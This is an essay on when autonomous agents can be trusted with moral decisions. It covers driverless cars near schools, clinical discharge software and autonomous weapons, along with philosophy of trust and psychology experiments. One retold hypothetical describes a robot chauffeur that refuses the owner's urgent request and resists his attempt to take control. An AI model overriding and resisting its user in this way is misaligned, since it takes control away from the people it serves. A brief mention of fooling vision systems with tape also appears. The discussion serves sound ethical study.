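# Trusting Autonomous Agents with Moral Decisions on the Road, in Medicine and in War

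## What does trusting a machine with a moral decision involve?

Self-driving cars, hospital software that ranks patients and weapons that pick their own targets all make or influence decisions that can lead to people's deaths. An *autonomous agent* is a machine that chooses among courses of action itself, so that nobody can fully list its behaviour in advance. "Chooses" here does not imply that the machine has a mind. Most of what these machines do is routine, but some of it involves *morally complex decisions*, in which people's interests, rights or duties conflict and facts alone do not settle what to do. Psychologists, philosophers and engineers have all asked when people should trust a machine with such a decision, but they have often meant different things by "trust".

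### Three decisions

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove at 17 mph past a queue of cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car and hurried across the road between two of the waiting vehicles. The robotaxi braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet away.

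The speed limit does not settle how fast the car should have gone. Driving more slowly delays passengers and the traffic behind a little, and it protects children who may or may not step out. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car hit the child at under 6 mph. By the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This is decent evidence about braking, but the model presumably starts the human driver at 17 mph too, so it doesn't show whether that was the right speed beside a row of cars with children getting out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, took up that wider question. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close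 to a school at drop-off time.

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. The hospital uses *clinical decision support*, software that gives clinicians predictions, alerts or recommendations about a patient. It predicts that the first patient has a 60% chance of dying without the bed and 45% with it, while the second has a 30% chance without it and 5% with it. Ranking patients by their risk of dying puts the first patient on top. Ranking them by how much the bed would help puts the second on top, because it cuts that patient's risk by 25 percentage points, compared with 15 for the first. Even if all four predictions are correct, someone still has to decide which ranking to use. That is a *value choice*, a design decision that puts one person's interest, or one kind of harm, ahead of another.

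The weapon case comes from an interview with David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist, published as Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*. Someone orders a robot to "Clear this room of hostile forces" without knowing how it will move through the room or whom it will treat as hostile. Such a robot is an *autonomous weapon system*, a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A man with a rifle may be about to fire or about to surrender, and his family may be next to him. Waiting to find out protects the man and his family but exposes the soldiers coming in behind the robot. Better sensors would help the robot tell whether he is about to fire or surrender, but they would not determine how much danger soldiers should accept to protect a stranger's family.

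### Automated and autonomous, reliance and trust

An *automated* machine follows a procedure set by its makers, as a lift does when someone presses a button. Definitions of *autonomous* vary, but in *Finding Trust and Understanding in Autonomous Technologies*, an essay first published in December 2016, Danks says they share the idea that an autonomous system makes substantive decisions and plans of its own, and so may do something nobody expected. The boundary between automated and autonomous is blurry. In the Increment interview, Danks preferred to talk about autonomous *capabilities*, because a weapon that perceives a target and takes some simple action differs a good deal from one that also plans.

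*Reliance* means acting on the expectation that something will work, as people do with lifts, without any belief about its motives or values. *Trust* involves more than reliance. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, reports that psychologists most commonly define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. One well-known definition adds the expectation that the other party will do some particular thing. For a moral decision, the relevant expectation is that the other party will act well. Some philosophers object that only people can be trusted in this sense, since a machine has no goodwill to count on.

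*Trustworthiness* is whatever makes a system deserve trust, whether or not people recognize it. Everett and colleagues distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness because the two often differ. People can avoid a safe system, or form a good impression of a bad one from a few superficial cues. Everett and colleagues therefore recommend *calibrated trust*, which matches how trustworthy the system is in the case at hand, rather than simply more trust. A passenger might reasonably trust a robotaxi on a dry, empty avenue and be much more wary of it outside a school.

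### Knowing what and knowing why

Danks describes two bases for calibrating trust. One is knowing *what* an agent will do. He trusts his computer because he knows how it will behave, including when it will break down, and he stops trusting it when it starts to surprise him. He doesn't need to know why it behaves that way. The other basis is knowing *why* an agent acts. His wife sometimes surprises him, but he trusts her because he understands her beliefs, values and personality. Similarly, she trusts him to drive safely because she knows the kind of reasoning behind his driving, even though she can't predict each manoeuvre.

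The first basis suits automated machines but is poorly suited to autonomous ones, which people build partly to find good courses of action that people would miss. Preventing these surprises would remove much of the benefit. Danks gives the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that won a game against the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that Danks thinks no human player would have made.

That leaves the second basis, which Danks thinks can mislead people. People work out one another's reasons quickly because they think in roughly similar ways. They infer a machine's reasons in the same way, and get them wrong. Suppose a ball rolls into the road. Most human drivers slow down, because a child may be running after it. Passengers in a self-driving car see the ball and assume that the car will also allow for a child. The car's software may register only an obstacle, and steer round it without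 slowing. By then the passengers may have watched hours of sensible driving and drawn the wrong conclusion about the reasons for it.

Danks was writing in 2016, and a present-day robotaxi may well slow for the ball. But a passenger who watches the car brake still cannot tell whether the system treats a ball as a sign of children or brakes for any small moving object. The difference matters when the sign is a scooter lying on the kerb, because a system that responds only to moving objects might not slow for it.

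Danks considers building cars that reason enough like people for passengers to read them correctly, though he notes that this would require a massive change in how companies develop them. The later interview points to something less demanding. Danks told Increment that to judge whether a system will do the right thing in new circumstances, one has to know what it prioritizes, how it values the world and what actions are open to it. Knowing why a machine acts can then mean knowing which factors its software considers, how much weight each gets and which it leaves out, and need not involve a hidden personality. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) is less convinced that trust needs such insight, since people cannot see into each other's minds either, and a dog handler comes to trust a dog through long familiarity. That seems right as a description of how trust grows, but familiarity is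 a less reliable guide to when trust is deserved, because the passengers in Danks's example were familiar with their car too.

### Performance trust and moral trust

Danks's distinction concerns the grounds for trust, whereas the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied what people believe about an agent when they say they trust it. They collected 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled", "reliable" and "honest", and asked participants to place each on a scale from trust in an agent's capacity to more personal trust. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, recall that they expected two dimensions but found four: reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. In a follow-up, other participants sorted 32 trust-related terms into those four categories, plus one for everything else, and largely reproduced the groups.

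The resulting questionnaire has 16 items, four for each dimension: reliable (such as "predictable" and "consistent"), capable ("competent" and "meticulous"), ethical ("principled" and "has integrity") and sincere ("candid" and "genuine"). People rate an agent on each item from 0 to 7, or tick "Does Not Fit" if the word seems absurd for a machine. Reliable and capable make up *performance trust*, the belief that an agent can do its task and will do it dependably. Ethical and sincere make up *moral trust*, the belief that it follows moral norms and does not mislead.

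People seem to separate trust in a robot's performance from moral trust, but only partly. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle had 759 adults read short stories about robots at work and rate each robot twice. In one story, a robot picks out suspicious airport travellers for full-body pat-downs and at first completes the task seven times out of ten. A month later, depending on the version, it succeeds ten times or only four, or it follows all of the airport's procedures or disregards them. The ratings for reliable and capable rose and fell together, as did those for ethical and sincere. But news about one quality also changed the ratings of others, and the changes meant to show capability or sincerity had little effect on the ratings. A laboratory study with a small humanoid robot, *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), also suggests a separation. After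 the robot violated participants' trust, moral trust dropped sharply, while the change in performance trust was not statistically significant. The study had only 14 participants, so the lack of significance could easily be due to sample size.

A later version of the questionnaire adds a fifth dimension, benevolence, and groups it with the moral dimensions. Malle and Ullman concede that scores on the different dimensions tend to correlate strongly. People may be able to make more distinctions than they use when they judge a particular robot.

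The measure records perceived trustworthiness, so a high moral score shows only that a machine has made a good impression. The Santa Monica crash makes it hard to accept Malle and Ullman's suggestion that the performance questions may be enough for automation such as self-driving cars. Nobody there disputes that the car could brake, but the regulator is asking about its caution near children, which is much closer to "principled" than to "competent". Whether performance or morality matters more seems to vary with the machine. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint covering 20 AI systems in which performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for Google Maps, and morality was the stronger one for autonomous killer drones.

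### Two weapons

Weapons are the clearest example of how the two kinds of trust can conflict. Wood, writing in July 2026, compares two targeting systems. One finds and strikes enemy targets dependably but ignores nearby civilians. The other strikes less dependably because its designers built in safeguards that restrict when it attacks. Wood gives no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. Each system faces 100 lawful targets and 10 cases in which an attack would harm civilians out of proportion to its military value. The laws of war forbid those 10 attacks under the principle of proportionality.

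| Invented figures | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets struck, out of 100 | 98 | 90 |
| Forbidden attacks made, out of 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Correct decisions, out of 110 | 98 | 100 |

On the 100 lawful targets alone, A beats B by 98% to 90%. If the ten forbidden cases are included, B leads with 100 correct decisions to A's 98. That lead depends on the proportion of forbidden cases in the test. If the test had 1,000 lawful targets and the same ten forbidden cases, with both systems unchanged, A would decide correctly 980 times out of 1,010, or 97%, and B 910 times, or 90%. The two systems tie at 125 lawful targets for every 10 forbidden cases. Above that ratio, plain accuracy favours A, even though it fired in every forbidden case.

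An evaluator who tried to fix the score by giving forbidden attacks extra weight would have to decide how many missed enemy vehicles equal one unlawful attack on a crowded street. Any number is a moral position, and the law sets none because it prohibits the attack. Some of the ten targets that B let go may kill people later. Those deaths belong in the argument, but they do not make A's ten attacks acceptable errors.

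Wood concludes that "Which system is more trustworthy?" is a flawed question because it reduces several qualities to one scale. That is a fair warning, but someone still has to decide which weapon to send, and the table leaves little doubt that B is the better choice anywhere near civilians. It is less clear why B held its fire. Its software may estimate civilian harm, or it may only fail to recognize targets in cluttered streets, in which case it would fire on a family in an open field. Both explanations fit the ten cases, which is the same problem Danks raises.

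### Why a good record falls short

A track record depends on what someone decides to count. For cars, the obvious choice is crashes. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was among the vehicles that passed a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas. The NTSB is investigating, and notes that the local school district has reported several such incidents since the start of the school year. There was no crash on 12 January, so a crash count would miss the incident. Yet the behaviour was serious enough for the road-safety regulator to open a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A petition also alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The regulator has yet to rule on it, and the opening notice, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school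 zones* (2026), lists no crashes or injuries, so a crash count would miss the alleged speeding too.

Hard cases are also rare, so an average score can hide how a system handles them, as in the example of the invented weapons. Most miles of driving don't involve a child behind a parked car. A system can drive ordinary miles well and earn an excellent score with almost no history in the situations where its priorities matter. More miles help only if they include more of those situations, and working out how many are enough is a hard statistical problem.

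Machines can also fail in situations that nobody thought to test. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* describes an imaginary weapon that mistakes a house for a sniper's nest and fires a rocket-propelled grenade into it, killing ten civilians. Soldiers who had fought in the area would have known that glare from a nearby glass building made that side of the street a poor place for a sniper at the hours when patrols usually passed. The weapon's programmers had not included glare, and the problem would not have shown up in a record compiled on other streets. Past success is an even weaker guide when opponents deliberately look for situations that cause failures. Danks pointed out to Increment that a few pieces of tape can make a car's vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and that an enemy in war will try very hard to find the equivalent for a weapon.

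Even a complete record would leave one last difficulty. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, and the people these machines endanger have often shown no such willingness. Passengers accept a risk when they book a robotaxi, and its owner accepts one by putting it on the road, but the person hit by an empty robotaxi in Santa Monica had done neither. A patient may not know that software ranked the patients on the ward, and civilians have no say in which weapon an army sends. Wood observes that the same lethal drone may be trustworthy to a regular unit fighting another army but not to peacekeepers, because their missions differ. This applies to the people who launch the drone, but a family living under its flight path has agreed to neither mission and has no reason to trust the drone just because the unit does.

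## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to ask which machines deserve trust. In their view, people can rely on a machine, but the concept of trust doesn't apply to it. Psychologists define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. That definition leaves out what the trusted party cares about or has committed to, which these philosophers think matters most.

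In a hypothetical case, a 72-year-old woman is recovering from pneumonia in hospital. A clinical decision support program estimates that she has a 3% chance of becoming dangerously ill within a week of going home. It recommends discharge for every patient below 5%, and her doctor agrees. Three days after discharge, she is in intensive care. The estimate may still have been accurate, since a 3% risk means that about three in every hundred such patients become that ill. She feels let down, but it is not obvious that she can sensibly feel let down by the program.

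### Disappointment and betrayal

The distinction between trust and reliance goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*. To trust someone is to count on their goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours counted only on his habits, which were so regular that they used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier writes, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. People can also keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. After someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may go on buying there because they expect the new security guards to deter poisoners.

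Katherine Hawley, another philosopher, replaces goodwill with commitment. On Hawley's account, to trust people to do something is to believe they are committed to doing it and to rely on them to do it. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) adopts this account, which avoids some well-known problems with goodwill. People trust strangers without assuming that the strangers wish them well, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* points out.

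*Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions* (Donati, 2024) quotes Hawley's example of a glass vase. If a friend agrees to look after the vase and carelessly breaks it, the owner may feel betrayed and demand an apology. If a shelf collapses under the vase, the owner may be upset, but it would be silly to feel betrayed by the shelf.

The careless friend also shows that betrayal doesn't require malice. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) holds that betrayal necessarily involves self-interest and an intention to harm, but the friend had no such intention and the owner still has a grievance. So the case against trusting machines needs a better basis than their lack of bad intentions.

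### Testing the argument

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies these accounts to AI. Someone who trusts, according to Ryan, has confidence in the other party, thinks it competent, is vulnerable to what it does, may feel betrayed if it fails and usually expects it to act from a certain kind of motive. AI can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability. It fails on betrayal and motive. Put briefly, the argument runs:

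1. Trusting someone means more than predicting what they will do. It means counting on their goodwill, or on a commitment that they can be blamed for breaking.
2. A machine feels no goodwill, and nobody can sensibly blame it for breaking a commitment.
3. So people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

Some theorists reject the first premise because they think that to trust someone is simply to judge that the risk of relying on them is low, whatever their motives. Ryan answers with the example of a sexist employer who treats female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. His employees can predict that he will treat them well, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. The example is persuasive, partly because it shows the problem with going by his record, which is likely to stay good only as long as the sanctions remain in place.

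The link between trust and betrayal has exceptions. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting misuse, hoping that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that such parents are more likely to be disappointed than betrayed. But this kind of trust makes sense only if the one trusted might respond to it, so it hardly applies to the discharge program.

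The second premise is easy to accept for goodwill. Ryan says that a trustee must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them, and a program that turns test results into a percentage has no such thought. Commitment is less straightforward. The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, whose view Donati describes, argue that artefacts have obligations that come from their functions. On this view, an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it has a strong disposition to do what its designers intended, or what keeps it useful. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have the kind of commitments that trust requires. Their doubt seems right, because a shelf also has a function, and Simion and Kelp's account appears to give it an obligation to hold up the vase.

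A machine that seems to make a moral decision is a harder test. Ryan retells a story by the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital quickly, but the robot refuses to drive through a red light, because its job is to protect the passengers, and resists when Tavani tries to take over. Tavani feels let down, but he concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its software left it unable to do anything else. That reason would also excuse people if, as some philosophers think, they can't do otherwise than they do either. A safer reason is that other people had already decided what the robot would do at a red light, and Tavani can complain to them.

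Ryan's argument covers only "narrow" AI, built for specific tasks. General-purpose systems complicate the second premise. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues contrast Anthropic, which discusses its model Claude much as if it were a person, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who proposes a "Scientist AI" designed to have no agency. They take no position on whether an AI could ever be a person. They argue that a safety argument cannot rest on both a system's lack of agency and its honesty, because honesty only makes sense for something that people could trust or distrust. Like Bengio's Scientist AI, the discharge program has no agency, so the patient can ask whether it is accurate but not whether it is honest.

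If Ryan is right, the hospital also has no reason to hold back from checking the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that beyond some point, the more people monitor someone, the less they trust them, and a doctor whose manager rechecks every decision may well resent it. The hospital has no such relationship with a program to damage, so it can audit every discharge the program recommends.

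### Would a more moral machine help?

Other philosophers have since gone further than Ryan, arguing that automated systems cannot be morally trustworthy and that it wouldn't help much if they could be. They define being morally trustworthy as doing the right thing for the right reasons, and they consider several ways designers might try to build this into a program.

The discharge program is a moral agent in the thin sense that its output has moral consequences, but those consequences are what worry people. Treating it as responsible makes little sense, because praise and blame are supposed to shape a conscience, and the program has none. Designers could have it correct itself after moral mistakes, so that it learned, for example, to stop recommending discharge for frail patients with nobody at home. It would be a better program, but "more reliable" already describes the improvement. These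 philosophers therefore propose reserving "trustworthy" for what "reliable" doesn't cover.

That leaves a program that acts on moral norms, which takes more than following a rule. They adopt the philosopher Allan Gibbard's theory that someone who acts on a norm either feels its pull or understands it as a norm, including that it could be the wrong one. They argue that present AI does neither.

More surprisingly, they claim that a program that did act on norms would be no easier to rely on. If a thoroughly decent person took over its job, the doctor would still have to judge whether this person's 3% estimate was correct, and decency doesn't help anyone predict the course of pneumonia. They suggest that good character matters most when someone has no record at a task, as when people let their partner cut their hair for the first time. A program tested on thousands of past patients does have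 a record, so nobody needs to judge it by its character.

On this view, the doctor needs information from the program about when to rely on it. Next to the 3%, it should show how reliable that figure is, the main reasons for it and what would change it. If the screen shows that the risk would be 7% for someone living alone, the doctor knows to ask the patient whether she lives alone, because that would put her above the 5% line.

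The reliability figure has to be about her. Supporters of the proposal mention the F1 score, which combines the share of a program's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it catches. But this score describes performance over a whole group of test patients, so everyone in the ward would get the same number. A range around her own estimate would be more useful. An estimate of 3% with a likely range of 2% to 4% supports sending her home. If the range is 1% to 12%, the program may have learned from very few patients like her, and the doctor should give its recommendation much less weight.

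All this works well for the estimate but not for the 5% line. Hospital records show who became ill after going home, so people can check the estimate against them. No record can show that 5% is an acceptable risk to impose on a patient to free a bed. That is a value choice, and a program can apply a bad one with perfect reliability. Decency may also be more useful than these philosophers allow. A decent colleague would probably mention, unprompted, that the 5% line was meant for younger patients, whereas a program will do so only if its designers thought of it.

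### The people behind the program

If trust belongs between people, the patient can still trust the people and organisations that built and chose the program. Ryan gives the example of eBay, whose users rely on its website and algorithms but trust the company to protect them from fraud. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) similarly describes trust in AI as trust in the relationships that connect the user, through the AI, with its developers, the organisations that deploy it and even lawmakers.

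This gives the patient better guidance than any theory about the program, because somebody chose 5%. If the hospital chose it after seriously weighing the danger to patients like her against the needs of those waiting for a bed, she was unlucky. If it chose 5% to empty beds faster and told her that the computer had found her fit to leave, the hospital betrayed her, even though the program worked as its designers intended.

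She may have trouble finding out which of these happened. The supplier may have set 5% as a default, the hospital may have assumed that the supplier had good reasons, and the doctor may not know that there is a cutoff. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* argues that worries about AI's effect on trust in clinical practice have merit, since patients may have to rely on systems that can be reliable but not trustworthy. If the doctor cannot explain the recommendation, the patient has less information for deciding whether to trust the doctor.

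The same concern leads some critics to complain that talk of "trustworthy AI" shifts responsibility away from developers. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission called for trustworthiness in AI technology itself, as well as in the people and organisations around it, and the EU's AI Act later adopted the phrase "trustworthy AI". Ryan objects that this raises the machine's status and lets its makers deny responsibility for its design. A carmaker could blame a crash on the car's own decision. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* likewise warns that designing "trustworthy" artefacts can obscure the moral responsibility of the people and institutions involved. Everett and colleagues add that developers could misuse certification labels for trustworthy AI, much as some companies greenwash their products.

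The evidence for the complaint is weaker than the argument for it. Everett and colleagues cite one study in which people made more errors in simulated flight tasks when they had AI recommendations, and another in which people felt less responsible for decisions in a simulated drone strike when an AI assisted them. Both studies are about people who use AI, and as the review describes them, neither tested whether calling the AI trustworthy made any difference or whether anyone blamed the developers less. The expert group's guidelines also call for mechanisms to ensure responsibility and accountability, as Ryan acknowledges. A company could certainly use the phrase as an excuse, but whether it often works as one is still an open question.

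### Between a shelf and a colleague

Donati thinks both sides leave out the moral dimension of dealing with autonomous agents. It may be wrong to treat them as moral agents, but Donati considers it equally wrong to treat them as mere objects. A driverless car that swerves towards one pedestrian rather than another, or a drone that decides whether to attack, does something that a collapsing bookshelf does not. Donati places such machines between people and objects on a spectrum of trust.

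High stakes alone cannot make a machine something we trust rather than only rely on. A snapped lift cable can kill people, but nobody concludes that lifts deserve a richer kind of trust. Donati considers a similar objection about landmines and replies that a landmine, unlike an autonomous weapon, doesn't assess the situation before it goes off. This argument is stronger than the appeal to high stakes, and it fits well with Baier's point that people who entrust something to others usually leave them some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond that discretion, even if he meant well. Shelves have no discretion, the discharge program has very little because it compares one number with another, and a robotaxi driving past a school has a good deal.

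Donati's middle position remains a sketch, and Donati admits that this kind of trust is hard to define precisely. Its one clear requirement is that the machine's decisions fit society's moral values and the expectations of the people who use it. In the patient's case, the hospital would have to examine the 5% line itself as well as the accuracy of the estimates. It might ask whether a patient frightened of going home should face the same line as one desperate to leave. Ryan could demand the same of the hospital without saying that anyone trusts the program, so the disagreement in this case is largely about words. The disagreement would matter more for a machine with so much discretion that nobody could point to a single number and ask who chose it.

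### Handlers

Dogs are hard to place if we divide the world into people we trust and things we rely on. Ryan groups them with computers and lifts, because a dog that tears up the couch disappoints its owner but doesn't betray anyone. Wood thinks the trust between handlers and working dogs is richer than that, and uses it as a starting point for thinking about AI. Armies give dogs dangerous work even though a dog's mind is opaque and it may disobey. Much depends on what the dog has learned to put first. Wood suggests that if two Labradors are told to fetch, the one trained for hunting will charge off with little regard for obstacles, while the one trained to assist a blind person will make sure above all that its owner is safe.

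Wood wants the people who work with opaque AI systems to see themselves as handlers rather than users. A handler would help train the system and try to trick or break it. In the field, the handler would decide whether conditions were suitable for using the system, and refuse to use it if the danger to civilians was too great. Afterwards, the handler would help find out what had gone wrong and have a say in any retraining. The handler would also answer for what the system does, although it is debatable how far anyone can fairly be blamed for an act that nobody could have foreseen.

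Wood develops the model for war but intends it for medicine too. Under it, the patient's doctor would have watched the program during testing, and might have remembered that it tended to underestimate the risk for older people whose fever had dropped quickly. The doctor might then have decided to keep the patient in hospital for another night.

The comparison has limits, several of which Wood points out. Bad training affects one dog, but a faulty program may be running on many machines at once. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, usually in a particular situation, whereas a program's mistake comes from bad data, coding errors or enemy interference and may be a sign of a larger fault. Soldiers are also supposed to treat machines as replaceable, so too much attachment to them is dangerous. Wood cites a news report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve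 a robot. Finally, dogs can show sincerity, but Wood finds it unclear how an AI could be sincere.

Wood's model would face further problems in hospitals, where a doctor on rotating shifts may use a dozen programs and a supplier can replace any of them overnight with a version that makes different mistakes. Wood also wants handlers to regard the system as a teammate, whether or not it is an agent. That could backfire if, as in the drone-strike study, people feel less responsible when an AI helps them. Even when the model works well, only the handler gets to know the system. The patient has to trust her doctor to know the program, much as a passer-by trusts a police officer to control the dog.

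### What people do anyway

Everett and colleagues accept that the philosophers who say nobody can genuinely trust AI may be right, but they argue that people still treat it as something to trust. They cite a preprint in which participants found "I trust the AI" natural to say, but not the same sentence about the moon or the number five. This test is fairly easy to pass, because nobody depends on the number five to do a job. "I trust this rope" also sounds natural, although few people think a rope has good intentions. Their review also includes stronger evidence. People apply social rules to computers, and in virtual reality they adjust their moral judgements to match those of a group of AI avatars, as they do with a group of humans.

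If people respond this way, replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" in official documents will do little to change what patients think. The wording on the hospital's screen may matter more. A patient who reads "You are ready to go home" may well take it as advice from something that has considered her interests. If the screen instead shows that three in a hundred patients like her become dangerously ill within a week, and that the hospital sends people home when the figure is below five, she can ask her doctor who chose that threshold.

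## Do people accept machines making moral decisions?

Patients may not want a computer deciding when they go home, however carefully the hospital words its screen. Psychologists have tested this reluctance mostly with short stories about life-and-death decisions. Some readers are told that a person makes the decision and others that a machine does, but the stories are otherwise almost the same. On average, people are less willing to accept the machine, though how much less depends on the decision, the exact question and what they compare the machine with.

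### The same decision, made by a machine

Much of this research starts from experiments that Bigman and Gray published in 2018 in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. They recruited people online from the United States and Canada, usually about 120 for each version of a story. Participants rated whether it was appropriate for the person or machine in the story to make such moral decisions, whether it should be the one to make them, and whether it should be forbidden from making them. Together, these ratings give a permissibility score from 1 to 5.

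In the driving scenario, participants read only that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that either a human driver or a computer program would make them in a new car model. In the medical scenario, a car has hit a boy called Jason, who will probably be paralysed. Surgery could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate, and Jason dies. In the military scenario, either Colonel Jones or a computer system called CompNet fires a missile at a terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad. The terrorist survives, and four children on their way to school die.

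| Decision | Machine | Human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, no outcome given | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.53 |
| Parole, no outcome given | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.62 |
| Surgery, the child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.90 |
| Drone strike, four children die | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.28 |
| Same strike, compassion not mentioned | 1.65 | 2.77 | 1.12 |
| Surgery, the child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.72 |

Even the doctor and the colonel score below 3, the midpoint of the scale, when children die. So some of the machines' low scores probably reflect unease about the decision itself, such as operating on a child without his parents' consent. The gap between the human and machine scores is a better measure of aversion to machines. It is widest for parole, where participants had read that remorse and the victims' emotional testimony matter, which may have made a computer look like a poor choice before they thought about its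 accuracy.

The stories about the failed surgery and the failed strike were also biased against the machine, describing it as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the human as having plenty of it. Bigman and Gray therefore repeated the strike story without either description. The gap narrowed only from 1.28 to 1.12, so the wording explains little of it.

Good outcomes didn't remove the aversion either. In one version, the missile kills the terrorist and causes only minor injuries to bystanders. Scores were higher than after the failed strike, but the gap between colonel and computer did not change significantly. HealthComp also scored lower than Dr Jones when Jason made a full recovery. Bigman and Gray conclude that people aren't simply assuming that machines will produce worse results. This conclusion is slightly hasty, because one good result is weak evidence about the next decision.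 A reader could be glad that Jason recovered and still expect HealthComp to choose badly for other children.

### Would a mind make a difference?

Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people think moral decisions require a mind. They distinguish *agency*, the capacity to think and plan, from *experience*, the capacity to feel things such as pain and fear. In the parole experiment, participants rated the human committee 3.88 out of 5 for agency and the computer 2.73. For experience, the ratings were 3.70 and 1.20. When the analysis controlled for ratings of mind, the gap in permissibility was no longer statistically significant for the failed surgery and the failed strike, and it shrank by more than half for parole.

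An analysis like this shows that two judgements are correlated, but not which one causes the other. People who dislike a decision may see less of a mind in whoever made it. The strike experiment provides weak evidence of this, because participants saw more mind in the decision-maker if the missile hit its target.

A better test is to change how much mind people perceive and see whether permissibility changes too. Participants found it more acceptable for a human, Colonel Jones, to decide on a strike when the story gave him a greater capacity for thought or for feeling. The effect was much weaker for a machine. Participants heard HealthComp describe itself either in a flat voice, as a system without emotions, or in an expressive voice, as one that could feel. The expressive version raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could easily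 be chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that the emotional machine also unnerved people, and they call the result inconclusive. The increase in perceived experience may have been too small, since Dr Jones scored about 4 in the other surgery experiments.

A warmer voice would have been a poor reason to trust HealthComp even if it had won patients over, because it might not change which of them the system sends to surgery.

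### A better record

People respond to a machine's competence, at least when they can compare it with a human's. Bigman and Gray asked some participants to choose between a machine, HealthComp, and a doctor, Dr Jones. When both had a 75% success rate, only 7% chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95%, 72% chose it.

Other participants rated either HealthComp or Dr Jones, but not both, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. Among them, a higher success rate made no significant difference. HealthComp with a 95% record scored 2.63, while Dr Jones with an average record scored 2.94. Patients usually hear one recommendation, without a success rate for the alternative, so this less encouraging result is probably closer to what happens in hospitals.

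*The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023), a review of the experimental research, reports that people want machines to be much better than humans but overestimate how good humans are. In a representative sample of US drivers, the median respondent claimed to be in the top 25% and thought that two-thirds of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. A car that is safer than the average driver may not sound safe enough to someone who believes this.

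### Ending a life and prolonging it

*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants. The results suggest that people object to particular decisions by machines rather than to machines deciding at all. Most of the stories used in the experiments are set in 2051 and concern a man who has been in a coma for five years and will probably never wake up. A human or robot doctor either turns off his life support or keeps it on.

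An English-speaking sample gave the robot 0.76 points less moral approval than the human, on a 7-point scale, for turning off the life support. The gap was 0.52 points in a Czech sample. Neither sample showed a significant difference for keeping the life support on.

Perceived mind alone can't easily explain this pattern, because the robot has the same mind whichever option it chooses. Laakasuo and colleagues treat their finding as separate from that of Bigman and Gray, who asked whether the machine should be making the decision at all. The findings are compatible, since someone might think that a robot should never have been allowed to decide and still be relieved that it kept the patient alive.

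Another possible explanation is that people doubt the robot's competence and want it to make the safe choice, since wrongly turning off life support can't be undone. When the story described both doctors as highly competent, the gap for turning it off was no longer significant. But a gap of 0.47 points appeared for keeping it on, which is the safe choice, so this explanation is incomplete too. In an experiment with no human doctor for comparison, explaining how an AI reached its decision raised approval by only about 0.2 points.

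The abstract also says that the gap disappeared for active euthanasia, including when a doctor removes a respirator at the patient's request, but the detailed results support a much weaker claim. In this experiment, a conscious, terminally ill patient repeatedly asks to die, and the doctor responds in one of four ways. The robot received significantly less approval than the human for withholding treatment, giving pain relief that proved fatal and sedating the patient to cause death. The difference was not significant for withdrawing the respirator, but the estimate still favoured the human by 0.29 points, and the margin of error allowed for a gap of up to 0.70.

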